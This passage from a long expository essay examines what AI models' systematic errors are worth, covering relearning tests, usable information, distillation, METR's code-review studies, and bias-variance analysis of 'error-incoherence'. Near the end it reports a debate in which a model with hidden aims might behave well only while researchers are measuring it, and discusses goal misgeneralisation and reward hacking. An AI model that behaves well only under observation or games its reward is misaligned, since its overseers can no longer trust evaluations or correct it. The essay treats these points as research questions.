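| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an earlier model got them wrong) | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual views) | 0.27 | 0.92 |

When the new images closely resembled the old ones, a model's accuracy on the old images was the better predictor of its accuracy on the new ones. Otherwise, the distance between its wrong answers and the right ones was a much better predictor. For example, ResNet50 got 73.3% of the ImageNet photographs right and 31.6% of those in ObjectNet. A version of CLIP, a model that learned from images with captions, got 64.1% right on ImageNet, but its mistakes were closer to the right answers, and it got 50.4% right on ObjectNet.

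These two models also show the main weakness of the evidence. Of the 75 models, 36 had learned from class labels and 39 partly from language. Within each group, accuracy on ImageNet predicted results on most of the collections well. It no longer did when Shi and colleagues combined the groups, because the language-trained models did worse on ImageNet but better elsewhere. Those models had also seen far more varied images, possibly including drawings and art. Their training could have caused both the closer mistakes and the better results, without either leading to the other.

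Another experiment gives some evidence that the closeness itself matters. Shi and colleagues retrained the last layer of several models with an extra term that rewarded giving more probability to classes near the right one. A ResNet50, stronger than the version above, improved from 36.5% to 42.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R, while its accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Most of the other models gained between one and three points on ImageNet-R.

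Even if the link is causal, it connects a model's mistakes on familiar images to its right answers on different ones. Shi and colleagues did not track the images a model got nearly right to see whether it later got them fully right.

### Errors that last through training

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) followed the same errors over time. They trained a small language model on 100 million words and tested it repeatedly on 67 classes of English grammar. Each class had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one that broke a rule. The model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

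In 34 classes, the model favoured the grammatical sentences both early in training and at the end. In the other 33, it first favoured the ungrammatical ones, and it corrected only ten of these classes by the end, leaving 23 wrong, about a third of the total. Manna and colleagues conclude that the model settled most of its preferences in roughly the first fifth of its training.

The errors followed a pattern. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other and then keeps the preferences that result. For example, one pair of sentences contrasted the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A model that relies only on neighbouring words will prefer the wrong sentence, because only the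 end of the sentence shows that something is missing.

This explanation fitted 12 of the 14 lasting errors that Manna and colleagues considered fair tests. But it also fitted all 30 classes they examined from those the model got right from the start. The model may therefore have used the same shortcut to get many of its right answers, so they aren't strong evidence of grammatical knowledge either. Manna and colleagues judged the fit informally, because they had not yet built a word-pair model to check it.

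The study counts against the idea that a structured error is usually a stage on the way to the right answer. The Collatz models described earlier are a similar case, since giving them more examples of the cases they got wrong did not help overall. There are several reasons for caution, though:

- Manna and colleagues themselves doubt some of the test classes. One compares "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to", where the grammatical sentence happens to contain a much rarer verb.
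- They classified each class by adding up a measure of improbability over all its sentences, so a few very odd sentences could decide the result.
- They trained a single small model on little text, and the older GPT-2 does better on the same test.

A model that prefers the wrong sentence only slightly is closer to the right answer than one that prefers it strongly. Manna and colleagues do not report whether these near misses were more likely to disappear with more training.

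### Success on one test set and not on another

A related problem with the relearning test is that success on one kind of new input may not extend to others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a few examples from one data set. At many points during training, they tested each model on that data set and seven others.

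Scores on two unfamiliar test sets usually rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether they were still related once this general improvement was removed. They did this in three steps:

1. For each unfamiliar test set, fit a curve that predicts the model's score there from its score on the familiar data.
2. At each point in training, subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The difference is called the residual.
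3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for two test sets. This is their partial correlation.

Suppose a model scores 85% on the familiar data, and the curves predict 70% on test set A and 60% on test set B. If it scores 74% and 57%, the residuals are +4 and −3. The partial correlation is positive if the residuals usually have the same sign and negative if they usually have opposite signs. When it is positive, a model that does better than predicted on A will probably do better than predicted on B too.

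Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the partial correlations between test sets. The same two sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The plain scores also varied widely. One version of the 30-billion-parameter OPT model got 86.0% on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

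The result means that a model's unexpected success on one test set is little help in predicting how it will do on the next. Results on one test set can still help predict results on another, because a model's general improvement is real and often useful. The study covers a single task with three training runs per model, and random variation in the scores would make any real relationship harder to see.

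The finding is also relevant to LCA-on-the-Line. That paper compared different models, so differences in size and earlier training could explain some of its correlation. Boglioni and colleagues removed those differences by comparing stages of the same model.

### What fast relearning can come from

The most serious objection to the relearning test is that a model can learn quickly for reasons unrelated to the rule. Cai and colleagues found a clear case using versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, from different stages of its training on text and computer code. The model could hardly add at all in the format they used, so they fine-tuned each version on short sums. The longer a version had trained on text and code, the better it did on sums longer than those in the fine-tuning. The same was true for finding paths through mazes, which the model had never met in that form. The benefit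 must have come from something more general than addition, perhaps a better ability to keep track of positions in a long string.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed an early form of the relearning test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took models that failed on a difficult test set and fine-tuned them on a few examples from it. If a model recovers and keeps its old abilities, its training data probably had a gap. If nothing changes, the model probably has a weakness. If its old abilities suffer, the new examples probably conflict with the old ones. Quick recovery can also come from a shortcut the model finds in the new examples.

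All three outcomes occurred. One of the models that had failed when the researchers added "and true is true" to a sentence recovered more than 90% of its lost performance after 100 examples. Models that failed on misspelled words hardly improved. On questions that involved numbers, one model recovered completely after 100 examples, but its performance on ordinary questions fell. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model had learned to reason about numbers so quickly, and found that following three simple rules was enough to get more than 80% of the questions right. For example, about a third of the questions contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these had the same answer.

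The test can also miss knowledge the model has, because the result depends on the training method. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained medium-sized language models on easy reasoning problems and tested them on harder ones of the same type. One method, reinforcement learning, rewarded correct final answers. After Llama 3.2 1B practised this way on arithmetic problems of up to five steps, its accuracy rose from 16% to 87% on six-step problems and from 3% to 27% on problems of eleven or more steps. The other method trained the models to reproduce worked solutions, and it made them worse on some problems.

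Training on the easiest problems first made no consistent difference compared with mixing all the problems. A model that has already mastered easy problems may therefore have no advantage over one that learns easy and hard problems together.

A large saving shows that earlier training left something useful behind, but identifying what it left requires control models with different kinds of earlier training. If the saving is small, the model may still have learned something useful that this method of training did not use.

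### Retraining the three-digit adder

For the adder, the new examples would be sums of random numbers below 10,000. A researcher would retrain copies of the adder on, for example, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 sums, and test each copy on new sums from the same range. The training sums should include numbers with fewer than four digits, because models trained only on four-digit numbers can fail on shorter ones.

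The score should be the share of correct thousands digits, because the adder does no better than guessing in that column. With exact match, it would have a large saving over an untrained model just because it can already add the other three columns.

The test needs at least three control models of the same size. Apart from the untrained one, each would first train on the same 10,000 pairs of numbers as the adder, but with different answers:

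| Model before retraining | What it brings to the new sums |
|---|---|
| Three-digit adder | Column addition with carries |
| Untrained model | Nothing |
| Copier, which writes out the first number | Reading digits and laying out an answer |
| False adder, which uses a made-up table where, say, 3 and 4 give 9 | Combining the digits in each column, but by the wrong rule |

In an invented example, the untrained model needs 2,000 sums to get 90% of the thousands digits right, the copier needs 800 and the adder needs 200. The adder needs 90% fewer sums than the untrained model and 75% fewer than the copier. The second figure is the better estimate of what the adder gained from knowing how to add. Comparing the adder with the false adder is useful but harder to interpret, because the false adder may be slow only from having to unlearn its table.

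Even if the adder needs less retraining than the copier, it could just be quick to memorise a new column. The thousands column has only 200 cases, because there are 100 possible pairs of digits, each with or without a carry. A model would meet all of them in about 1,200 random sums on average, so the researcher should keep ten of the 100 pairs out of the retraining and test the models on those. If the adder gets them right sooner than the copier does, it is probably applying what it learned in the other columns. If it gets only the practised pairs right, it has memorised the answers for the new column.

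The adder will probably do poorly on this test. Its absolute position codes seem to make it learn each column separately, and Jelassi and colleagues found that models with such codes needed ten times as much priming as models with relative codes. The test would need more than one retrained copy, because the models that Cai and colleagues trained differed widely even when only the random starting point changed.

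## What a wrong answer is worth to someone who uses it

Most people who use a model can't retrain it, so they have to decide what to do with the answer they have. The value of a wrong answer depends on what they already know and can work out, so the same answer can save one person most of the work and mislead another.

### Information that a reader can use

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The standard measure, mutual information, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show why this can be unrealistic in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though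 a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

Xu and colleagues therefore make the reader part of the definition. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method f gives a probability to every possible right answer y, either after seeing some evidence x or without it. The reader's remaining uncertainty is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any method in V achieves,

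and the usable information is the amount by which the evidence reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y without evidence) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning, where the amount of usable information depends on both the data and the model reading it.

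Usable information is never negative on average, because its definition lets the reader ignore the evidence, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative in a single case. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and without it both answers are equally likely. A reader who gives the model's answer a probability of 90% gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, when it is right and loses log₂(0.5/0.1), or 2.32 bits, when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.53 bits, so the model is useful overall even though every wrong answer does harm. A wrong answer can help only if the reader knows something about how the model goes wrong.

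### Another model as the reader

Another model can also use wrong answers. In distillation, researchers train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A teacher that classifies images gives a probability to every class, including the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that these probabilities hold much of what the teacher has learned. For example, a model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

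Their main example is handwritten digits. A teacher might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and do the reverse for another 2. This shows which digit each image resembles, but such small numbers hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a "temperature", T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the teacher's score for class i and qᵢ is the resulting probability. At T = 1, the first image is a million times as likely to be a 2 as a 3. At T = 20, it is only about twice as likely, so the student has to pay attention to the 3.

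A small network made 146 errors on the test images after ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network's softened probabilities (distillation). The larger network made 67. The comparison slightly favours distillation, because the ordinary training had no protection against overfitting.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still got 87% of the 3s in the test right, and 98.6% after they raised one number that controlled how readily it answered "3". They chose that number using the test images, so the second figure is a little too high. The student had never seen a 3, so it must have learned what one looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. Giving some training examples more weight than others can't explain this result, because none of the examples were 3s. *Born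 Again Neural Networks* (2018) asks whether distillation might work just through that kind of weighting.

*Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) splits these probabilities into an average for each class and a deviation for each image. The average can show that birds resemble aeroplanes, but only the deviation can show which images of a 2 look like a 3. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) found that larger teachers distinguish less sharply between the wrong classes, so a larger teacher isn't always more informative. It also found that teachers of different sizes largely agree on which classes are alike.

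The teacher's preferred answer in the digit experiments was almost always right, so those experiments show the value of the probabilities behind an answer more than the value of a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing wrong answers themselves. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of its experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole. The researcher slightly alters each picture so that a trained network misclassifies it. A second network then trains only on the altered pictures, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, so every picture that looks like a cat is labelled "guacamole" and every picture that looks like guacamole is labelled "cat". The second network still correctly identifies many ordinary pictures of cats.

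Ilyas and colleagues attribute such results to patterns in images that predict the class well but mean nothing to people. On this account, the alteration adds a guacamole pattern to the cat picture, and the guacamole label fits that pattern. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* offers a geometric explanation, in which each altered picture lies just across the first network's boundary between the classes. A network that learns to separate the altered pictures therefore ends up with much the same boundary.

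Under either explanation, the wrong labels are useful for training another network because they pass on what the first network had learned. But a person who learned the two words from the same labelled pictures would be misled into swapping them.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A wrong answer usually does less harm if the user can tell that it is wrong. In the matrix experiments described earlier, Charton found that a single number calculated from the model's output, the condition number of its answer H, was enough to identify most failures. The model's usual error was that the columns of H were not perpendicular. The condition number is the most that H stretches any vector divided by the least, and it equals 1 when the columns are perpendicular and have length 1.

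The condition number averaged 1.01 for right answers and 1.28 for wrong ones. A rule that accepted answers with a condition number below 1.045 and rejected the rest was correct in 99.3% of cases, compared with 92.0% for accepting everything. It rejected 96.7% of the wrong answers, and more than 99% of the answers it accepted were right.

For matrix inversion, the user can predict whether the model will fail without running it. The condition number of the input matrix averaged 15.8 when the model succeeded and 640.5 when it failed. Predicting failure above a cut-off of 62 was correct in 98.0% of cases, compared with 89.0% for always predicting success. The user could send matrices above the cut-off to a different method.

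Charton seems to have chosen both cut-offs from the same matrices used to test them, but with 50,000 matrices and only one number to set, this should make little difference. The practical benefit here is small, since a user can check the answers with a few matrix multiplications. Charton expects such tests to matter more in areas like theorem proving. Voting across repeated answers can also detect errors, if the errors vary between attempts.

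### Code that passes its tests

An automatic check often covers only part of what the user needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this for software in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had faults in their documentation.

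METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair each submission. The average was 26 minutes for code that had passed and 42 minutes for all 15 submissions, which implies about 48 minutes for code that had failed. By these figures, even the failed code was worth repairing, because the original developers had taken an average of 78 minutes to do the tasks themselves.

The estimates are very rough, as METR says. The reviewers could compare the model's code with the developers' finished code, which someone doing the repair would not have. The estimates may also leave out time spent understanding the model's code, and the tasks the model passed may have been easier.

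*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Afterwards, they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. The trial tested developers working alongside AI rather than repairing its finished work, but it shows that people can badly misjudge how much time a flawed answer saves them.

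Newer tools seem to have reversed the result. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They probably understate the speed-up, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that by November 2026, METR put the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times.

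METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes, the most recent by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. That adjustment matters because they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

The reviewers also gave a form of partial credit by rating how far each change had progressed towards being acceptable. Counting any change rated above 80% as a success reduced the gap between the tests and the reviewers from 35 percentage points to 24. The gap should have fallen further if most rejected changes had been near misses. Human-written changes also did better under the easier standard, and the AI's results relative to them were much the same. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR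 does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work.

### Repairing or starting again

The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a near miss. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields including architecture, video and game design. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A little over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

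Success also depends on who is judging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Mazeika and colleagues use a second score that does measure partial progress. Judges compare two AI systems' attempts at the same project and choose the one closer to being acceptable. These choices are used to give each system a rating, with human work fixed at 1,000. In 2025 the systems' ratings ranged from 411 to 509. Newer systems generally did better, although every system failed almost every project.

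Their measure of cost savings, however, treats a failed attempt as infinitely expensive, so it assumes the client pays a freelancer the full price. Suppose a freelancer would charge $200 for a project, the AI's attempt costs $5, and a freelancer could repair it for $60. The client would save $135, but the index would record no saving. Some failures would be much harder to repair, such as the eight-second videos the judges found when clients had asked for eight minutes. A working game with amateurish graphics is closer to a near miss.

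To decide whether to use a model, a user can compare the expected cost with the cost of doing the task without it. Let s be the cost of starting from scratch, c the cost of getting and checking the model's answer, and p the chance that the answer is right. Let d be the share of wrong answers that the user detects, r the average cost of repairing one, and h the cost of a wrong answer that goes unnoticed. Using the model saves money if

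c + (1 − p) × (d × r + (1 − d) × h) < s.

If the user detects every error and always starts again, d is 1, r equals s, and the condition becomes c < p × s. For a project that takes a person 11.5 hours, a success rate of 2.5% leaves the user about 17 minutes to get and check the AI's work. The judges in the original study needed 11 minutes on average just to assess an attempt, even with the freelancer's version for comparison. A success rate of 41.3% leaves the user about 4 hours and 45 minutes.

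A model that is never right can still be worth using if its answers are quick enough to repair. In METR's software study, none of the submissions reviewed was right (p = 0), but repairing one took an estimated 42 minutes (r), compared with 78 minutes to do the work without the model (s). If the estimates are correct, a developer who could get and check the code in less than 36 minutes would save time. By the same formula, if a missed bug creates ten hours of work, missing one wrong answer in ten adds about an hour to the average time lost to a wrong answer, which is more than METR's estimate for repairing one.

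### What the adder's wrong answers are worth

For the three-digit adder, we can calculate the usable information exactly. The true sum of two four-digit numbers is the output plus 1000 × (A + B), where A and B are their thousands digits. The sum of two random four-digit numbers contains about 13.9 bits of information. How much of this the output supplies depends on the reader:

| What the reader can do | Bits gained from the output |
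|---|---|
| Only accept the output as it stands or ignore it | 0 |
| Learn how outputs relate to true sums, without seeing the question | 10.0 |
| The same, but also see the two thousands digits | 10.7 |
| Add four-digit numbers unaided | 0 |

The first reader gains nothing because the output is never right. The second can work out everything except A + B, which accounts for the missing 3.9 bits. The third already has 3.2 bits from the thousands digits and gets the rest from the output, and the last doesn't need the adder.

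A fifth reader might treat the output as a rough estimate and fit a straight line to predict the true sum from it. Xu and colleagues show that usable information then corresponds to the R² measure described earlier. For the adder, R² is 1/81, or about 1.2%, so the output is a very poor estimate of the sum's size, even though it gives the last three digits correctly.

A student model trained to match the adder's probabilities would also learn to drop the thousands, because those probabilities hardly depend on the thousands digits.

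The wrong sums are easy to detect, as explained earlier, and to repair one the user has to add only one column out of four. The wrong products are less useful. If a′ and b′ are the last three digits of each number, the true product is

output + 1000 × (A × b′ + B × a′) + 1,000,000 × A × B,

so the user has to work out three more products. In long multiplication, that takes 7 of the original 16 single-digit multiplications. As the numbers get longer, both wrong answers lose value, but the product loses it faster. With ten-digit numbers, the user still has to add 7 of the 10 columns, or do 91 of the 100 multiplications.

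The wrong product also contains information that most readers can't use. The model answers 32,768 for 3,128 × 4,256. A reader who hasn't seen the question and knows only that the last three digits are right still has about 99,000 possible answers. But 32,768 is the product of two numbers below 1,000 in only two ways, 64 × 512 and 128 × 256. With nine possible thousands digits for each number, that leaves at most 162 possible answers. The reader has to know the multiplier's rule and factorise its output to narrow the answer down this far.

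## Whether systematic errors are safer than random ones

Anyone who knows the rule behind a model's errors can correct them. For everyone else, a consistent error may be harder to notice than a random one, because asking again gives the same wrong answer. A powerful AI system that reliably does the wrong thing would also need different safety precautions from one that behaves erratically.

### Bias and variance

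Statisticians divide a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. With squared error,

average error = bias² + variance.

Traditionally, researchers measure variance by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead took a single trained model and asked it the same question many times. They define error-incoherence as the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

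error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time. A value of 1 means its answers are right on average and all the error comes from inconsistency.

If a question has four options and the first is right, the right answer can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always picks the second option has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its bias² is 1² + 1² = 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. Voting among its answers never helps, because every vote is for the same wrong option.

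Now suppose that a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

- bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48
- variance = 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72
- error-incoherence = 0.72 / 1.20 = 0.6.

Here the variance is also the probability that two answers to the question differ, so a user who asks twice will notice a contradiction 72% of the time. Voting also fixes the error, because the right option doesn't need a majority and gets the most votes among 100 independent answers about 99% of the time.

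Error-incoherence alone doesn't determine whether voting will work, as two more examples show:

| How often the model picks each option (right one first) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Result of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 | Wrong |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 | Right |
| 30%, 40%, 15%, 15% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.5 | Wrong |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | Right |

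The model in the last row makes only one kind of mistake, but it counts as highly incoherent because it doesn't make that mistake every time. Conversely, a model that repeats the same wrong answer each time it gets a given question has an error-incoherence of 0, even if no rule connects its answers to different questions. The measure therefore shows whether errors repeat, not whether they are structured.

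### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The study tests an idea from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In a small survey for that post, five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. The rankings are evidence about people's impressions more than about how the entities behave.

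Hägele and colleagues measured behaviour directly. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since replaced. The tasks were

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result
- questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals
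- a synthetic task for small transformers trained from scratch, which had to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

They collected at least 30 answers to each question from the language models. For GPQA and MMLU, they sampled three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance on these questions comes from changes in the prompt rather than from random sampling. Their main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic measure of error, but squared error gave similar patterns.

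Their clearest finding is that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors. This held for all the tasks and leading models they tested, whether they measured length in words of reasoning, actions or steps. Harder questions also take longer, so to control for difficulty they split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

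Telling models to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger reasoning budget probably gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In the synthetic task, increasing the size from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters reduced bias much faster than variance, so the models improved more at identifying the goal than at reaching it reliably.

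Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. But an AI agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one and start another. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong file one time in ten, averaging over more attempts won't bring the file back.

### What the measure leaves out

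The first version of the study used the term "incoherence". In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that readers would take this to mean a general inability to pursue goals. A model with tiny variance and far smaller bias would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. One of the study's authors replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

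RobertM also argued that the summary gave too much weight to the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. An author answered that two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the synthetic task, showed a clear increase. Neither of these is good evidence about how large language models fail. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues fairly describe the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

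*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different objection to the comparison of longer and shorter answers to the same question. It suggests that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can make more of them seem plausible. The greater variety among longer answers would then come from the questions rather than from the models. This explanation is reasonable, and the experiment doesn't rule it out. It matters less to a user, who can still treat an unusually long chain of reasoning as a reason to ask again.

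The dispute about safety is harder to settle with these experiments. Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. RobertM replied that a model with hidden aims could behave well whenever researchers were measuring it. An author of the paper answered that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true if the failures appear in the test, but otherwise the test contains no such error to divide into bias and variance.

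### When one fix is enough

The argument for preferring systematic errors is that they can be predicted and corrected. If a kitchen scale always reads 20 grams too high, its owner can subtract 20 grams from each reading. If the scale is off by a random amount each time, the owner can't predict the error, know its limit or subtract it, although averaging many readings would help.

*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about programs that extract information from medical records. If a program misses a term that isn't in its dictionary, adding the term corrects every case at once. Random errors, such as those caused by new misspellings, have no common cause. Fixing them one at a time requires so many special cases that the program gets worse elsewhere, so the paper advises developers to document these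 errors and decide whether the remaining error rate is acceptable.

Their distinction between systematic and random errors differs from the one between bias and variance. A program that misreads an unusual misspelling the same way every time makes a random error in their sense, but its error-incoherence is 0. An error can repeat on one input without sharing a cause with errors on other inputs, and a single fix can correct them all only if they share a cause.

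*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a good example of errors that repeat but have no simple fix. It uses 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. For the typical model, 90.6% of the variation in error came from differences in its average error from question to question. The other 9.4% came from differences between its answers to the same question, which implies an error-incoherence of at most about 0.09.

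Every model tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones, but this trend explained only about 17% of the error that repeated. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction to questions with known answers. It removed the models' overall tendency to guess too high or too low, but the errors on individual questions stayed as large as before. So predicting a model's error on a question mostly required having already seen the model answer that question.

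These results also contradict a commenter on RobertM's post who thought that harder tasks would obviously produce more inconsistent errors. The estimation questions were hard (the best single model was within the right order of magnitude only 34% of the time), but the errors were very consistent. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may be one reason their results differ from those of Hägele and colleagues.

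### Errors that survive repetition

If a model's answers tend to be wrong in the same way, additional answers add little information. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of votes,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are worth about 2.6 independent ones. With the 0.906 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, 30 answers are worth about 1.1.

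Their direct test is consistent with this. Averaging the estimates of 30 copies of a model reduced the error by 1.7% for the typical model and 5.4% at most. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

Letting the copies discuss their answers made the problem harder to see. After three rounds, the spread of estimates within a team had fallen by 93%, but the copies' shared error had hardly changed. A user who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident in answers that were about as wrong as before.

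Random errors have the advantage of making a model's answers disagree, which warns the user even when nobody knows the right answer. This only works if someone asks the question more than once.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A systematic error can also look like competence. The standard example is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. A commenter on RobertM's post recalls an agent in a platform game that had learned to go right instead of going for a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, both goals earn the same reward, just as addition and the three-digit adder's rule fit the same training sums. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still jumps over obstacles skilfully but keeps going right.

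An agent that gets stuck or wanders is obviously failing. But an agent that crosses the whole level without a mistake, and whose failures would be almost entirely bias, may seem to be doing well, especially if nobody checks whether it got the coin.

The same commenter uses this example to explain why the balance between bias and variance might matter for more powerful systems. A very capable agent with the wrong goal usually has no reason to act randomly, because it knows what would serve that goal, so its failures should be consistent. If an agent's skills break down in new situations, its failures could instead depend on irrelevant details. On this argument, high variance is mild evidence that the agent doesn't have the wrong goal, which is the more dangerous kind of failure.

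The argument has at least one exception. Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games against an opponent. A player using this strategy would behave differently each time without being confused.

Hägele and colleagues also separate two sources of bias. A model may depart from its training objective, or that objective may differ from what its designers wanted. They worry that the second will dominate as models improve, because better training makes a model follow a badly chosen objective more faithfully. Their revised post therefore recommends relatively more work on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers measure success. So their argument doesn't imply that systematic errors will stop mattering.

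### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking a different model is not a reliable way to get round a systematic error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

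Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce agreement, particularly among accurate models, which would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Both explanations affect what we can infer about the models from their agreement, but if a wrong option tempts enough of them, a vote among the models will still give the wrong answer, whatever the reason.

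More recent studies found similar patterns:

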